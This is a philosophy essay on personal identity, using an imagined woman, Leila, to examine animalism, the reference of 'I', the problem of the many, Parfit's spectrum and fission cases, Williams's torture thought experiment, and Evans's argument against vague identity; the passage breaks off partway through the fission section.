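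The last candidate is a brief stage of a person. Some philosophers think that things extend through time as roads extend through space, by having a different part at each point. On this view, the Leila who exists during this second is part of a much longer-lasting Leila, and both are thinking.

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, lists stranger candidates, such as an immaterial soul, a bundle of perceptions and something like a computer program. He argues that Leila is the organism, a view called animalism. He reasons that the human animal in her chair is thinking, and that she is the only thinking thing there, so she is that animal.

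Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these claims. Hardly anyone denies that there are human animals. Some philosophers deny that animals think, but it is hard to see what would stop the animal in the chair from thinking, since it has a healthy human brain and years of education. Sydney Shoemaker answers that only something that persists through psychological continuity can have mental states, which would exclude all organisms. McMahan and Parfit say that the animal thinks only in a derivative sense, by having a part that thinks, much as a car is noisy because its engine is.

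The remaining option is that there are two thinkers in the chair. Olson replies that Leila should then wonder which one she is. She may be sure she is the person and not the animal, but the animal has the same evidence and is just as sure. In *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, Brueckner and Buford find this argument's premise about what she could know implausible. Olson also objects that the animal would meet every ordinary definition of a person, so there would be two people in the chair.

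### Thinking "I" without being what "I" refers to

Noonan, in *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, accepts on behalf of Locke's followers that both the animal and the person think. But he distinguishes the thinker of an "I" thought from what the thought is about. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its "I" refers to the person, so the thought is true. On this account, Leila can work out whether she is the animal or the person, because she is whatever her "I" refers to, and "I" refers only to persons.

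A word can usually refer to its user without being guaranteed to, even when used competently. Noonan's paper on Anscombe gives an example, adapted from one of hers. People in an imaginary society use the word "A" for whichever body they see from a special, limited angle, the way each of us sees our own chest and hands. Normally this is the speaker's own body. But if someone rewired a man's senses so that he saw another man's body from that angle, he would be correct to use "A" for the other man. Unlike "A", however, "I" doesn't depend on perception.

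A harder question is why the animal can't refer to itself when its thoughts are just like the person's. Noonan answers that no present thought can guarantee the right kind of past and future. Just as a woman who never marries can't truly be called a bride, however much she resembles one, something that doesn't last through psychological continuity can't be what "I" refers to. If "I" refers only to things that last in that way, this explains why the animal is excluded. The only reason Noonan offers for accepting that restriction is the common intuition that a person would go wherever her transplanted brain went.

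Olson concludes in *Thinking Animals and the Reference of 'I'* (2002) that this kind of solution is at best partly successful. The solution also changes Kaplan's rule. Under that rule, "I" refers to whoever uses it, so if the animal uses it, the animal should be able to refer to itself. Noonan can say that the rule applies only to persons, but he and Olson disagree about whether the animal is a person.

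*The Plurality of the Self* (Cleeveley, 2024) suggests that "I" is ambiguous. On this view, when Leila sits in a chair, there is one stream of consciousness there, but it belongs to both an animal and a person. "I existed as a foetus" is true if "I" refers to the animal, and "I would go with my transplanted brain" is true if it refers to the person. Leila is not two things in any sense of "I", because each sense refers to only one of them.

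### Which sentences remain true

If "I" is ambiguous, Leila could say which sense she means, but most people have never thought about these candidates and may not mean one rather than another. Suppose nothing about how people use "I" decides between the four. We can then treat each candidate as a precisification and apply supervaluation. Suppose also that Leila's body weighs 65 kilograms and her brain about 1.4, and that one second is long enough for a stage to count as thinking.

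| What Leila says | Organism | Brain | Psychologically continuous person | One-second stage | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am thinking. | true | true | true | true | definitely yes |
| I weigh more than ten kilograms. | true | false | true | true | no determinate answer |
| I was once an embryo. | true | false | false | false | no determinate answer |
| I existed yesterday. | true | true | true | false | no determinate answer |
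| I was once an embryo, and I weigh less than ten kilograms. | false | false | false | false | definitely no |

Leila can be certain that she is thinking even if the question of what she is has no determinate answer. The same is true of "I am in this room" and most everyday statements people make about themselves.

It would be surprising if "I weigh more than ten kilograms" were neither definitely true nor definitely false, and Noonan's paper on Anscombe gives a good reason to remove the brain from the table. Noonan grants that brains may think, but argues that a brain's "I" thoughts are about the whole animal. When Leila steps on the scales and thinks "I weigh 65 kilograms", her brain is responding to evidence about the animal's weight, and nobody would call the thought a mistake. Once the brain column is removed, "I weigh more than ten kilograms" is definitely true when Leila thinks it.

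Believers in stages can also avoid the odd result about yesterday by saying that "I existed yesterday" is true of a stage if the right connections link it to a stage that existed yesterday. The sentence then has the same truth value whether "I" refers to the stage or to the longer person.

The embryo is a harder case. Olson points out that people looking at an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old foetus readily believe they are seeing something that will one day go to school. This fits the view that "I" refers to the organism, since nobody has any mental continuity with such a foetus. But many of the same people say they would go with their transplanted cerebrum, which fits the view that "I" refers to the psychologically continuous person. The organism and the person stay together in everyday life, so speakers have never had to choose between them. "I" may therefore be like "heavier than"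 before Newton, which loosely stood for both greater mass and greater weight.

That is the best case for saying that "Was I once an embryo?" has no determinate answer, but it isn't conclusive. Olson would say that only the organism is there, and an epistemicist could say that usage favours one candidate in a way nobody can detect. People may also be wrong about transplants, which they have only imagined. Olson suggests that they treat psychological continuity as proof of survival because it is extremely good evidence in real life.

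### Millions of candidates

Even if "I" refers to an organism, it may be unclear which one. Unger's *The Mental Problems of the Many* returns to a puzzle he published in 1980. A cloud thins out gradually, so no exact line separates its water droplets from those nearby. If we start with any collection of droplets that could be the cloud and swap one on its left edge for one just outside its right edge, the new collection has an equally good claim to be a cloud. If just thirty droplets are borderline, there are 155,117,520 ways to include fifteen of them. So there seem to be either more than 155 million clouds or none.

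Leila has borderline parts too, such as flakes of skin that are about to come off. The same reasoning suggests that millions of human animals are sitting in her chair.

Lewis's *Many, but almost one* (1999) offers two solutions. The first uses supervaluation. Each way of making "cloud" precise selects exactly one collection of droplets, so it is definitely true that there is one cloud, though no collection is definitely that cloud. In the second solution, all the collections are clouds, but they are almost identical, so we ordinarily count them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* quotes Lewis's comparison with a man who must cross two roads where they briefly merge. We would tell him that he has only one road to cross.

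Counting almost identical things as one doesn't always work. If it is unclear whether an attached garage is part of Fred's house, Fred still has only one house, even though the house with the garage is much bigger than the house without it. Supervaluation handles this case more easily, but *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) argues against it. Weatherson's *Many Many Problems* (2003) discusses several other objections, including that supervaluationists haven't yet explained how someone can have a belief about a single thing when it is vague which thing it is.

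If supervaluation works for "I", this kind of indeterminacy causes few problems. "I contain an even number of atoms" may have no determinate truth value, but "I am hungry" and "I am the only person in this chair" are true whichever candidate "I" refers to.

Unger thinks experience makes the problem worse. He doesn't mind having billions of overlapping digestive systems, since he regards this as little more than a choice of words. But he finds it incredible that billions of thinkers are tasting his chocolate. He suggests that a single immaterial self would avoid this, because it could interact with all the overlapping bodies. A less drastic reply extends Cleeveley's idea that one stream of consciousness can belong to two things. The candidates share almost all their brain cells, so they could share a single experience of chocolate. This reply gives up the assumption that every experience has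 exactly one owner, but it doesn't require a soul.

The puzzle is also a problem for Olson, whose argument depends on Leila being the only thinking thing in her chair. *Too Many Animals, Too Many Thinkers* argues that animalists must either give up their most successful argument or accept that animalism is false. If Olson says that millions of overlapping animals count as one thinker, his opponents can say the same about the person and the animal.

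In some possible cases, the candidates differ by much more than a few flakes of skin. Noonan describes conjoined twins who share a cerebrum, the part of the brain responsible for conscious thought, but have separate brainstems and other vital organs. There may be two organisms here thinking the same thoughts at once. If they think "I am tired", neither can single itself out, because whatever one does to direct its attention, the other does too. Noonan compares this to asking "Where is here?" without a particular place in mind. The speaker is in a room, a building and a city, and nothing determines which of them "here" refers to. Similarly, "I" may not pick out one person when someone says it before dividing into two people.

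McMahan and Tim Campbell describe the twins differently. They think there would be two organisms that don't think and one person who does, so "I" would have a definite referent. Noonan doesn't claim that his description is the only correct one, but he sees no reason to reject it except a wish to guarantee that "I" always refers to its user.

### Selves as stories and models

Some philosophers think that "What am I?" is a question about a self that is neither an organism nor any other object. In 1992 Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, even though it isn't one of the chair's atoms and may be in the empty space under the seat. Dennett thought that the self, which he called a "centre of narrative gravity", is the character at the centre of the stories people constantly tell about themselves.

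Some questions about fictional characters have no answer, such as whether Lewis Carroll's Alice likes porridge. On Dennett's view, the same could be true of questions about a self. Suppose Leila once quit a job partly on principle and partly out of boredom, and now asks whether she is a principled person. Her story so far may not contain an answer, but what she does next can supply one, much as a sequel can settle a question that the first novel left open.

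The comparison with fiction has limits, because Leila can be wrong about herself in a way that Carroll couldn't have been wrong about Alice. If she says that she quit on principle, but she mentioned only boredom in her old letters, her story is probably false. Her past actions and motives are facts whether or not she includes them in her story. Dennett's view is therefore most plausible for questions about what sort of person someone is, since answering them requires interpreting many such facts. It is much less plausible for questions about a person's weight or birthplace.

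Thomas Metzinger went further in 2003, arguing that there are no selves. He holds that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts, and that people seem to be directly aware of a self because they don't notice that it is a model. The rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, fits this account. They hid each participant's real hand, put a rubber one in view, and stroked both at the same time. Participants often came to feel that the rubber hand was their own.

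The rubber hand illusion is good evidence that people's sense of their own bodies depends on something like a model, which can change within minutes, but it is not evidence that what they are changes too. Participants who felt that the rubber hand had become part of their body were mistaken.

The main objection to drawing conclusions about identity from changes in how people see themselves is that a description of something can change even if the thing itself doesn't. Perry makes a similar point with his supermarket example. Suppose he had been thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store, but had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. The description wouldn't have fitted him, but his belief "I am making a mess" would still have been true, and about him. Kaplan's rule has the same result, since a speaker's beliefs about herself don't affect whom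 her "I" refers to.

Metzinger could accept all this and say that "I" can refer only to the organism that has the model. In that case, "What am I?" has a determinate answer, though not one that mentions an inner self. Dennett could reply that the objection misses his point, because he was talking about the character in the story. If Leila's question is about that character, revising the story can change the answer, and if the story is unfinished, her question may have no answer.

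## Whether there is always a fact about surviving

Some questions about Leila's character may lack answers because her story is unfinished. It is harder to believe that there may be no answer to whether she will be alive tomorrow. Suppose surgeons are going to rebuild much of her brain and body tonight. Someone will wake up in her bed, and Leila asks, "Will that be me?" She is asking about numerical identity, which means whether that person will be her rather than just resemble her.

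### What surviving might consist in

On the psychological account, Leila survives if the right mental links join her to the person who wakes up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a detailed version based on direct connections, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Connections from one day to the next are strong if there are at least half as many as nearly everyone has over that time. Leila is the same person as someone in the future if an overlapping chain of strong connections leads from one to the other, the chain has the right kind of cause, and no other person is at the end of such a chain. An old woman can therefore be the same person as a girl whose life she has forgotten.

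Unless someone stipulates a line, the psychological account allows borderline cases, even in this version, which seems to draw an exact one. If nearly everyone keeps at least 10,000 links overnight, a patient must keep at least 5,000 to survive, so 4,999 would be too few. But nothing about memory makes one half a better threshold than 45%, and nobody knows how to count the links exactly.

On the brain account, Leila survives if enough of her brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and no one else also has enough of it. How much is enough is vague. Animalists such as Olson think Leila is an organism and survives as long as that organism does. This view also allows borderline cases. A dying animal's organs fail at different times, so there may be no exact moment when the animal ceases to exist. It is also unclear how many of an animal's cells surgeons could replace at once without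 replacing the animal.

All these accounts are forms of reductionism about persons, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections. Other philosophers think it consists in something more. Leila may have an indivisible soul, which either is or isn't present in the person who wakes up. Or, even if there are no souls, her survival may be a further fact beyond the facts about her body and mind. Both views allow a yes-or-no answer in every case but don't guarantee one, because a soul could conceivably have unclear boundaries and a further fact could sometimes be unsettled.

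### From Leila to Greta Garbo

Parfit imagines three series of operations to argue that questions about survival sometimes have no answer. He is the patient in his own version, but Leila can take his place.

In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon flips switches in Leila's brain. Each switch replaces a few of her memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life and makes her character slightly more like his. If the surgeon flips them all, no psychological connection to Leila remains. It is hard to believe that flipping one switch could determine whether she survives. But if no single switch can, she survives even when the surgeon flips them all, and the psychological account is wrong.

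In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of her cells with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy her whole body and build a perfect copy out of new matter. If replacing a few more cells never makes the difference between surviving and not surviving, she survives this as well, and the brain account is wrong. One could accept both results and say that either kind of continuity is enough for survival.

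The Combined Spectrum is a problem for this compromise. The surgeons have a record of every cell in Greta Garbo's body when she was 30, and the new cells they give Leila are copies of Garbo's.

| Leila's cells that the surgeons replace | Who wakes up |
|---|---|
| None | Leila, exactly as she was |
| A few | Someone with nearly all of Leila's memories, but with eyes slightly more like Garbo's, a few apparent memories of Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting |
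| About half | Someone who is about as much like Garbo as like Leila, in body and mind |
| Nearly all | Someone very like Garbo, with a few of Leila's memories, habits and desires |
| All | An exact copy of Garbo at 30, with no connection to Leila |

Suppose the series contains 10,000 operations, and each replaces slightly more cells than the one before. There seem to be three options. Leila may survive every operation. There may be a sharp borderline, so that she survives operation 4,127, say, but not operation 4,128. Or there may be operations in the middle for which "Will that be me?" has no answer.

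Parfit thinks most people would find it least implausible that the patient survives in every case in the earlier series. They can't say this about the Combined Spectrum, because at the far end the surgeons destroy Leila and build a copy of a film star. So they must accept either that there is a sharp borderline between the cases where she survives and those where she doesn't, or that in some cases the question of whether she survives has no answer.

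Parfit finds a sharp borderline hard to believe for two reasons. The difference between neighbouring operations is trivial, whereas the difference between living and dying seems deep. Also, nobody could ever discover where the line was. Even if the operations were performed, there would be no reason to trust the first patient in the series who denied being Leila. People can be wrong about who they are. For example, an exact copy of Leila who remembered Leila's childhood might wrongly believe that she was Leila. Parfit concludes that there is no answer in the middle of the series. He doesn't prove this, but judges it less implausible than a sharp borderline, and he admits that it is very hard to believe.

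He tries to make it easier to believe by arguing that the unanswered question is empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this can still ask whether it is the same club, but there is nothing more to find out about what happened. By contrast, if two identical clubs exist at the same time, which one a man belongs to is a real question. In the middle of the Combined Spectrum, Leila can know which cells the surgeons will replace and which memories will remain. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit argues that she then knows the full truth about her future, and that "That will be me" and "That will be someone else" describe the same course of events.

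### Empty questions that have answers

Parfit usually treats "this question has no answer" and "this question is empty" as if they applied to the same questions, but a critic can object that they are different claims. If someone has seen a group of trees growing together on a hill, "Is there a copse on the hill?" may have the definite answer yes. But she learns nothing new about the trees from that answer, so the question is empty for her. If the future is open, it may be indeterminate today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but the question isn't empty, because a battle and a peaceful day are different events.

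So the emptiness of Leila's question doesn't show that it lacks an answer. If it does lack one, that is probably because "same person" is vague, and Parfit doesn't offer a theory of vagueness. An epistemicist could agree with him that both answers describe the same cells and memories, but add that only one is a correct use of "same person".

Questions about survival may also be empty much more often than the Combined Spectrum suggests. People could have used "same person" so strictly that nobody survived the loss of a single cell, or so loosely that Leila survived nearly all the operations. If a question about survival is empty whenever nothing in nature makes one of these ways of speaking better than the others, then "Will I survive the night?" is empty even on an ordinary night, though the correct answer in ordinary English is yes.

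Parfit comes close to accepting this. He says that once we know all the other facts, any remaining question about a person's identity is a question about language. He allows an exception if people are a natural kind, as animals are. If we saw an unfamiliar animal go through a strange transformation, we might need to learn more about its species to know whether it had survived or reproduced. But if every question about survival is empty for someone who knows the other facts, emptiness can't distinguish the middle of the series from the ends.

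### Fearing tomorrow's pain

If the person who wakes up will be in agony, it is especially hard to accept that there could be no fact about whether Leila survives. Williams (1970) explores this in *The Self and the Future* by describing one experiment in two ways.

In the first description, Leila and Omar enter a machine that gives each of them the other's memories and character. Afterwards, the experimenter will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks Leila beforehand to choose, on selfish grounds, who should get the money. If she picks the person with Omar's body and the experimenter does as she asks, that person will remember making the choice and congratulate herself. Leila and Omar seem to have exchanged bodies, and Leila seems to have chosen wisely.

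In the second description, someone tells Leila that he will torture her tomorrow but will do something else to her first. Here are six versions of what he might do.

| | What happens to Leila before the torture | What happens to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She loses all her memories. | nothing |
| 2 | She also undergoes a change of character. | nothing |
| 3 | She also acquires false memories of an invented life. | nothing |
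| 4 | Her new memories and character match Omar's. | nothing |
| 5 | They match because a machine copies them from Omar's brain. | He stays as he was. |
| 6 | The same as in 5. | He acquires Leila's memories and character. |

Leila clearly has reason to fear the pain in version 1, since people with amnesia can suffer. None of the later changes seems to give her less reason to fear it. Versions 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to Omar, and it is hard to see how that could affect whether she will be in pain. But version 6 is the experiment as first described, where it seemed that she would escape the torture by moving to Omar's body.

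One could reply that some versions are borderline cases, where there is no answer to whether the victim will be Leila. Williams thinks this may satisfy an observer but doesn't help Leila know how to feel. If she knew that one of five people would be hurt, she could be partly afraid and partly hopeful, because the victim would turn out either to be her or not. If she expected something horrible but had no idea what, she would at least know that it would happen to her. Neither attitude fits a borderline case. If she imagines feeling the pain, she assumes that the victim will be her, but if she decides that she can't imagine feeling it, she seems to assume that the victim will be someone else.

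Williams considers whether Leila could have mixed feelings about the victim's future pain. A man might have mixed feelings about a keepsake that has changed so much that it is unclear whether it is the same object. But he knows that he and the keepsake are different things, and Leila's difficulty is that she doesn't know whether she and the victim are different people. She also can't expect to be partly in pain, since the victim will be fully in pain.

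This is a powerful description of how hard it would be to be Leila, but it doesn't show that her question has an answer. In being afraid, she may just be assuming that there is one, as a child who fears a ghost assumes that there is a ghost. Parfit adds that the step-by-step reasoning proves too much. If no small change could ever remove Leila's reason for fear, she should also fear the pain of the copy of Garbo at the end of the Combined Spectrum. Williams himself drew no firm conclusion, and said he wasn't in the least clear which choice it would be wise to make before the experiment.

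### The case for a further fact

Some philosophers think there is always an answer to whether a person survives. Roderick Chisholm held that the question "Will I be the one who feels the pain?" must have a yes or no answer, whatever happens to a person's body and memories. He thought this was evident to anyone who seriously imagined facing the pain, and that people couldn't change the answer by agreeing to use words differently.

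Richard Swinburne thinks that someone could know everything that happened to a woman's brain, body and memories and still not know whether she had survived. In his main example, surgeons put the two halves of her brain into different bodies. He argues that if that kind of ignorance is possible, survival must be something more than these facts, and he believes that it consists in having the same soul. But the argument assumes that there is something more to know. Parfit agrees that we might know the other facts and be unable to say whether she survived, but he thinks this is because those facts are all there is to know.

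Parfit treats the existence of souls as a meaningful claim that evidence could have supported. In his example, a Japanese woman has apparent memories of life as a Celtic warrior, including where the warrior buried a bracelet in the shape of two fighting dragons. Archaeologists then find the bracelet in ground that nobody had disturbed for 2,000 years. If most people had memories like this, we might conclude that something other than the brain carries them from one life to another. We might also have found that brain damage either leaves a person's psychology intact or replaces it completely. The Combined Spectrum would then have a sharp borderline that surgeons could discover.

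Brain damage can weaken people's memories and change their characters to any degree. This is good evidence against souls that carry memory and character. It isn't evidence against souls that carry neither, but if souls are like that, a new one could take over Leila's body while she was reading a sentence, and nobody, including Leila, would notice. Someone who believes in such souls can say that Leila's question always has an answer, but can't say that she has ever had evidence of what it is.

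Another defence of the soul starts from the unity of consciousness. *Reasons and Persons* discusses people with epilepsy whose surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. If a researcher flashes the word "hat" on the left of such a patient's visual field, his left hand may pick out a hat while he insists he saw nothing. Parfit thinks these patients have two streams of consciousness, and that whether they are one person or two is an empty question.

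*Identity and Continuity of Experience*, a lecture on Parfit's earlier work, denies that a mind can divide in this way. It argues that nobody can have an experience without being at least dimly aware of it, just as a driver deep in thought is still dimly aware of the road. The comparison isn't convincing, because a driver can usually say that he saw the road if asked. The patient may have some awareness of the word that he can't put into speech, but insisting that he must have it assumes that his mind is undivided.

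The same lecture makes a better point about memory. Parfit wants to describe the facts about Leila's mind without saying whose mind it is, so he defines "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. The lecture replies that remembering a concert means recalling it as something one lived through, so a direct impression of another person's evening would be more like telepathy than memory. If that is right, we can't know everything the waking person remembers without knowing who she is. But Parfit needs to claim only that she has certain impressions and that events in Leila's life caused them. That seems enough to describe the operations, whatever we call the impressions.

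### A sharp line that nobody can find

Someone can believe that there is always an answer without believing in souls. An epistemicist can say that Leila's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, and that the way people use "same person" fixes exactly how many she needs. Nobody could find out the number, for the same reason that nobody could find out how tall a man must be to count as tall.

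Parfit calls it indefensible to hold that identity is always determinate while denying that people are separately existing things such as souls. He asks what could make it true that one patient is Leila and the next is not. The epistemicist can answer that usage makes it true, as it does for every other vague word. It is still surprising that usage could be so precise, but this objection applies to epistemicism in general.

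Parfit's other complaint was that a trivial difference couldn't separate life from death. This has force against the view that the line is both sharp and deep. In *Morality and Personal Identity*, Tännsjö argues that sharpness and depth are separate. He calls a notion deep if it connects with other things in interesting, systematic and general ways. Being water is deep because it helps explain why a liquid boils at 100°C, whereas being a chair explains very little. A notion can also have an exact boundary without being deep. For example, whether someone is at least 183 cm tall always has an answer, at least for practical purposes, but hardly anything depends on it.

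So an epistemicist could accept that operation 4,128 kills Leila and operation 4,127 doesn't, and add that the difference between them hardly matters. This makes the sharp line easier to believe in, but it gives up much of what people wanted from it, since they assumed there must be an answer because they thought it mattered so much. Tännsjö himself thinks identity may be deep as well, because moral claims depend on it. For example, if it is fair to punish only the person who committed a crime, being the same person helps explain why a punishment is fair.

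He also objects that Parfit concludes too quickly that when we can't tell whether someone survives, there is no fact about it. Scientists discovered that water is H₂O, and further work might similarly reveal exactly what survival consists in. If our present accounts are vague, he thinks, we should make them more precise. The comparison is imperfect because chemists found a hidden structure that explained how water behaves, while Leila already knows what the surgeons will do to every cell. Further work might still reveal a natural boundary among those facts. If it doesn't, we could make "same person" more precise only by deciding where to draw the line.

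### Evans's proof

If Leila's identity is sometimes unsettled, this could be because our words are imprecise or because the world itself leaves it open. Evans (1978) argues in *Can There Be Vague Objects?* that the world can't leave an identity open. Let "Leila" name the woman before the operation and "Zoe" the woman who wakes up.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is indeterminate whether Zoe is Leila. | This is the assumption that Evans wants to refute. |
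| 2 | Zoe has the property of being indeterminately Leila. | This restates line 1 as a fact about Zoe. |
| 3 | It is not indeterminate whether Leila is Leila. | Everything is definitely itself. |
| 4 | Leila lacks the property of being indeterminately Leila. | This restates line 3 as a fact about Leila. |
| 5 | Zoe is not Leila. | Zoe has a property that Leila lacks, and nothing can differ from itself. |

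Line 5 doesn't strictly contradict line 1, since it isn't the claim that Zoe is *definitely* not Leila. To get a contradiction, Evans suggests assuming that whatever is indeterminate is definitely indeterminate. Line 1 is then definitely true, and so is line 5, because it follows from line 1 by definite steps. But if Zoe is definitely not Leila, it isn't indeterminate whether she is, which contradicts line 1.

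Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, doubts the extra assumption because it rules out borderline cases of being borderline. The Combined Spectrum, for example, seems to have no exact operation at which the clear cases of survival end and the unclear ones begin. Priest also shows that in the logic with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, which allows truth-value gaps, the proof fails at an earlier step. If "Zoe is Leila" gets 0.5, it is simply true that this is indeterminate, so lines 1 and 3 both get 1. But "Zoe is not Leila" gets 0.5, so the argument leads from truths to something that isn't true.

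Believers in vague objects have other replies to the proof. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* concludes that they can object to every step, and *Multiple Actualities* develops a theory of worldly indeterminate identity that it presents as immune to the proof. Heck, in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, observes that philosophers hardly agree even on what the dispute is about. But each reply requires giving something up, such as an ordinary principle about identity or a familiar rule of logic.

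Even if the proof works, it doesn't show that every object has exact boundaries. Priest gives the example of the mountain that Nepalis call Sagarmāthā and Tibetans call Chomolungma. It is definitely one mountain, though nobody can say exactly where it ends. Similarly, there might be no exact moment when a dying woman stops existing, even if there is never any doubt about who she is.

### When the names are imprecise

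David Lewis thought that many readers had misunderstood Evans. According to the University of Manchester's account of his letters, Lewis thought Evans's proof supported the view that vagueness is in language. Identity statements can obviously be indeterminate when they contain imprecise names, so a proof that ruled this out would be mistaken. Lewis argued that Evans's proof fails in exactly these cases.

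To see why, suppose that two things overlap in the bed after Leila's operation. One, P, existed before the operation, and the other, Q, began to exist during it. "Leila" definitely refers to P, but nothing settles whether "Zoe" refers to P or Q. "Zoe is Leila" is true if "Zoe" refers to P and false if it refers to Q, so line 1 is correct. But line 2 is false, because only the reference of "Zoe" is unsettled. P is definitely Leila and Q is definitely not, so neither has the property of being indeterminately Leila.

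An argument about the planets contains a similar mistake. Its premises are that the number of planets might not have been eight, and that eight could not have been anything other than eight. It doesn't follow that the number of planets isn't eight, because the first premise is about what the phrase "the number of planets" might have picked out, not about a peculiar property of the number.

Someone who thinks the world itself is vague can't use Lewis's reply, because she thinks "Zoe" definitely refers to one thing whose identity is unsettled. The reply also requires both P and Q to exist. If Olson is right that there is only one thinking thing in the bed, "Zoe" seems to have nothing else to refer to. An animalist who accepts Evans's proof should therefore say that the animal in the bed definitely is or definitely isn't the one that went to sleep there. So whether Leila's question can lack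 an answer depends partly on how many things "Zoe" could refer to.

### Whether one account of survival is correct

Sider (2001) argues in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis* that there may be no fact about whether the psychological or the bodily account of survival is correct. Some questions about survival would then have no answer, even if neither account were vague.

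His argument starts from the theory that a word's meaning depends on nature as well as usage. Suppose a community has never distinguished gold from fool's gold and calls both "gold". Its word may still refer only to gold, because gold is a natural kind and fits most of what people say. On this theory, a word means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to usage. If two candidates tie for best, it is indeterminate which of them the word means.

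Sider thinks "person" is in this situation. If things have different parts at different times, something in Leila's chair lasts as long as her body does, and something else there lasts as long as her psychology does. Neither is more natural than the other, just as Victorian houses are not a more natural kind than Tudor ones. Usage also seems divided. At a funeral, people say both "Grandpa is gone" and "There's Grandpa, in the casket." Williams's two descriptions similarly lead us to opposite judgments. If we treat the two candidates as precisifications of "person", we get the following results.

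| What happens to Leila | Bodily candidate | Psychological candidate | Does she survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sleeps through an ordinary night. | yes | yes | definitely yes |
| She permanently loses her memories and character, but her body lives on. | yes | no | no determinate answer |
| A machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy on Mars. | no | yes | no determinate answer |
| Surgeons destroy her and build a copy of Garbo. | no | no | definitely no |

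Sider argues against the suggestion that people survive if they have *either* kind of continuity. He says this is a less natural candidate, because it joins two unrelated conditions, and that it fits usage less well. It can't explain why, when Williams's second description makes us think that Leila will feel the pain, we also think that she won't be the person with Omar's body.

The claim that usage is evenly divided is partly about what people say, and surveys can test that part. In 2010 Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno reported that the framing of the question affected people's answers, as Williams had suggested. When asked in general terms what survival requires, people tended to mention psychological characteristics such as memory. A concrete case about future pain could produce the opposite intuition, but people mostly still emphasised psychology after considering it. This supports Sider's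 claim that people have both intuitions, but suggests that usage may favour the psychological account.

Professional philosophers are more divided. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view. About 35% favoured the view that a person survives if a machine destroys them and builds a copy from new matter, while 40% favoured the view that the person dies. We would expect this division if the question had no determinate answer, but philosophers are also divided about many questions that have one.

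It can also be unclear what people mean when they answer surveys. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more likely to deny that a man was the same person if a brain injury had made him cruel than if it had made him kind. They may have meant that he was numerically a different person, or only that he was no longer his true self. Sider doubts that these two meanings are always sharply divided, though he thinks that in milder cases people are usually talking about similarity.

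Sider admits his conclusion is conditional. If Leila has a soul, or if there is exactly one person-shaped thing in her chair, nearly everything she says about herself is about that one thing, and there may be a definite answer to whether it would survive losing her memories. He thinks there must be a fact about which things exist, even if there is none about which of them we call a person. Future philosophers might also discover that one account is simpler, or think of a case that decides between them. The argument shows how the dispute between the two accounts could lack an answer even if nothing about what happens to Leila is mysterious, but it doesn't prove that the dispute lacks one.

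### Whether attitudes can settle it

If the facts and our present words leave open whether Leila survives, perhaps people can settle it themselves. Parfit considers picking an arbitrary point in the Combined Spectrum and agreeing to call everyone before it Leila. Every question would then have an answer. But Leila would be foolish to regard the last operation before the line as survival and the next one as death, since the difference between them is trivial and someone else chose where to put the line.

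Conventionalists hold that people's attitudes and practices help to determine what they can survive. Imagine a society in which everyone commutes by a machine that destroys the traveller's body and builds a copy at the other end. Commuters look forward to arriving, keep the promises they made before leaving, and feel guilty about what they did the day before. In another society, people regard the same machine as a way of dying and mourn anyone who uses it. A conventionalist can say that both societies are right about themselves. In 2010, Mark Johnston defended a view of this kind, in which a person's deep dispositions to identify with people in the future determine what she can survive.

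Williams finds it absurd to appeal to convention when the question is what someone should fear. Lawyers can reasonably use convention to decide who owns a piece of property after a confusing series of changes. But the victims in versions 5 and 6 are exactly alike, so if Leila has reason to fear the pain of the person with her body in version 5, she can't lose that reason in version 6 just because others now have grounds for giving her name to someone else.

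This is a good objection to the view that other people's choice of words could save Leila from pain. It is weaker against Johnston's view, which appeals to her own dispositions, and these may include her fear. If she can't help dreading the victim's pain, a conventionalist of this kind might conclude that she will be the victim. But her attitudes don't change how much pain there will be, and it is hard to believe that she could escape torture by ceasing to identify with the victim. A conventionalist must accept that in such cases there is no deeper fact about who suffers that could make Leila's attitudes right or wrong.

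Conventionalism doesn't guarantee an answer either. Leila might look forward to her trip when she thinks about the beach on the other side and dread it when she looks at the machine. Or she might dread it beforehand and be grateful afterwards, and a conventionalist would have to say whether her earlier or later attitudes count. If her survival depends on whether she identifies with the person who arrives, and she neither quite does nor quite fails to, then whether she will survive is unsettled for the same reason as whether Juliet believes in equality.

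## Asking an oracle what will happen to oneself

After each of Leila's operations so far, only one person woke up who might have been her. In fission, an imagined case in which one person is continuous with two later people, two such people wake up. Suppose Leila's body is dying, and so are the brains of her two identical sisters. Surgeons will divide her brain and put one half into each sister's body. One woman, Lefty, will wake up in a room on the left, and another, Righty, in a room on the right. Each will remember Leila's life, have her character and believe that she is Leila.

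Beforehand, Leila consults an oracle that knows every physical and psychological fact. It can tell her what each woman will say, feel and eat for breakfast. She asks, "Which of the two will be me?"

### What the oracle could reply

People have survived strokes that disabled half of their brain. So if the surgeons transplanted one half of Leila's brain and destroyed the other, she would presumably survive. This makes "Neither" a strange reply, because it would mean that Leila dies only because both transplants worked. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, asks how twice the success could lead to a failure.

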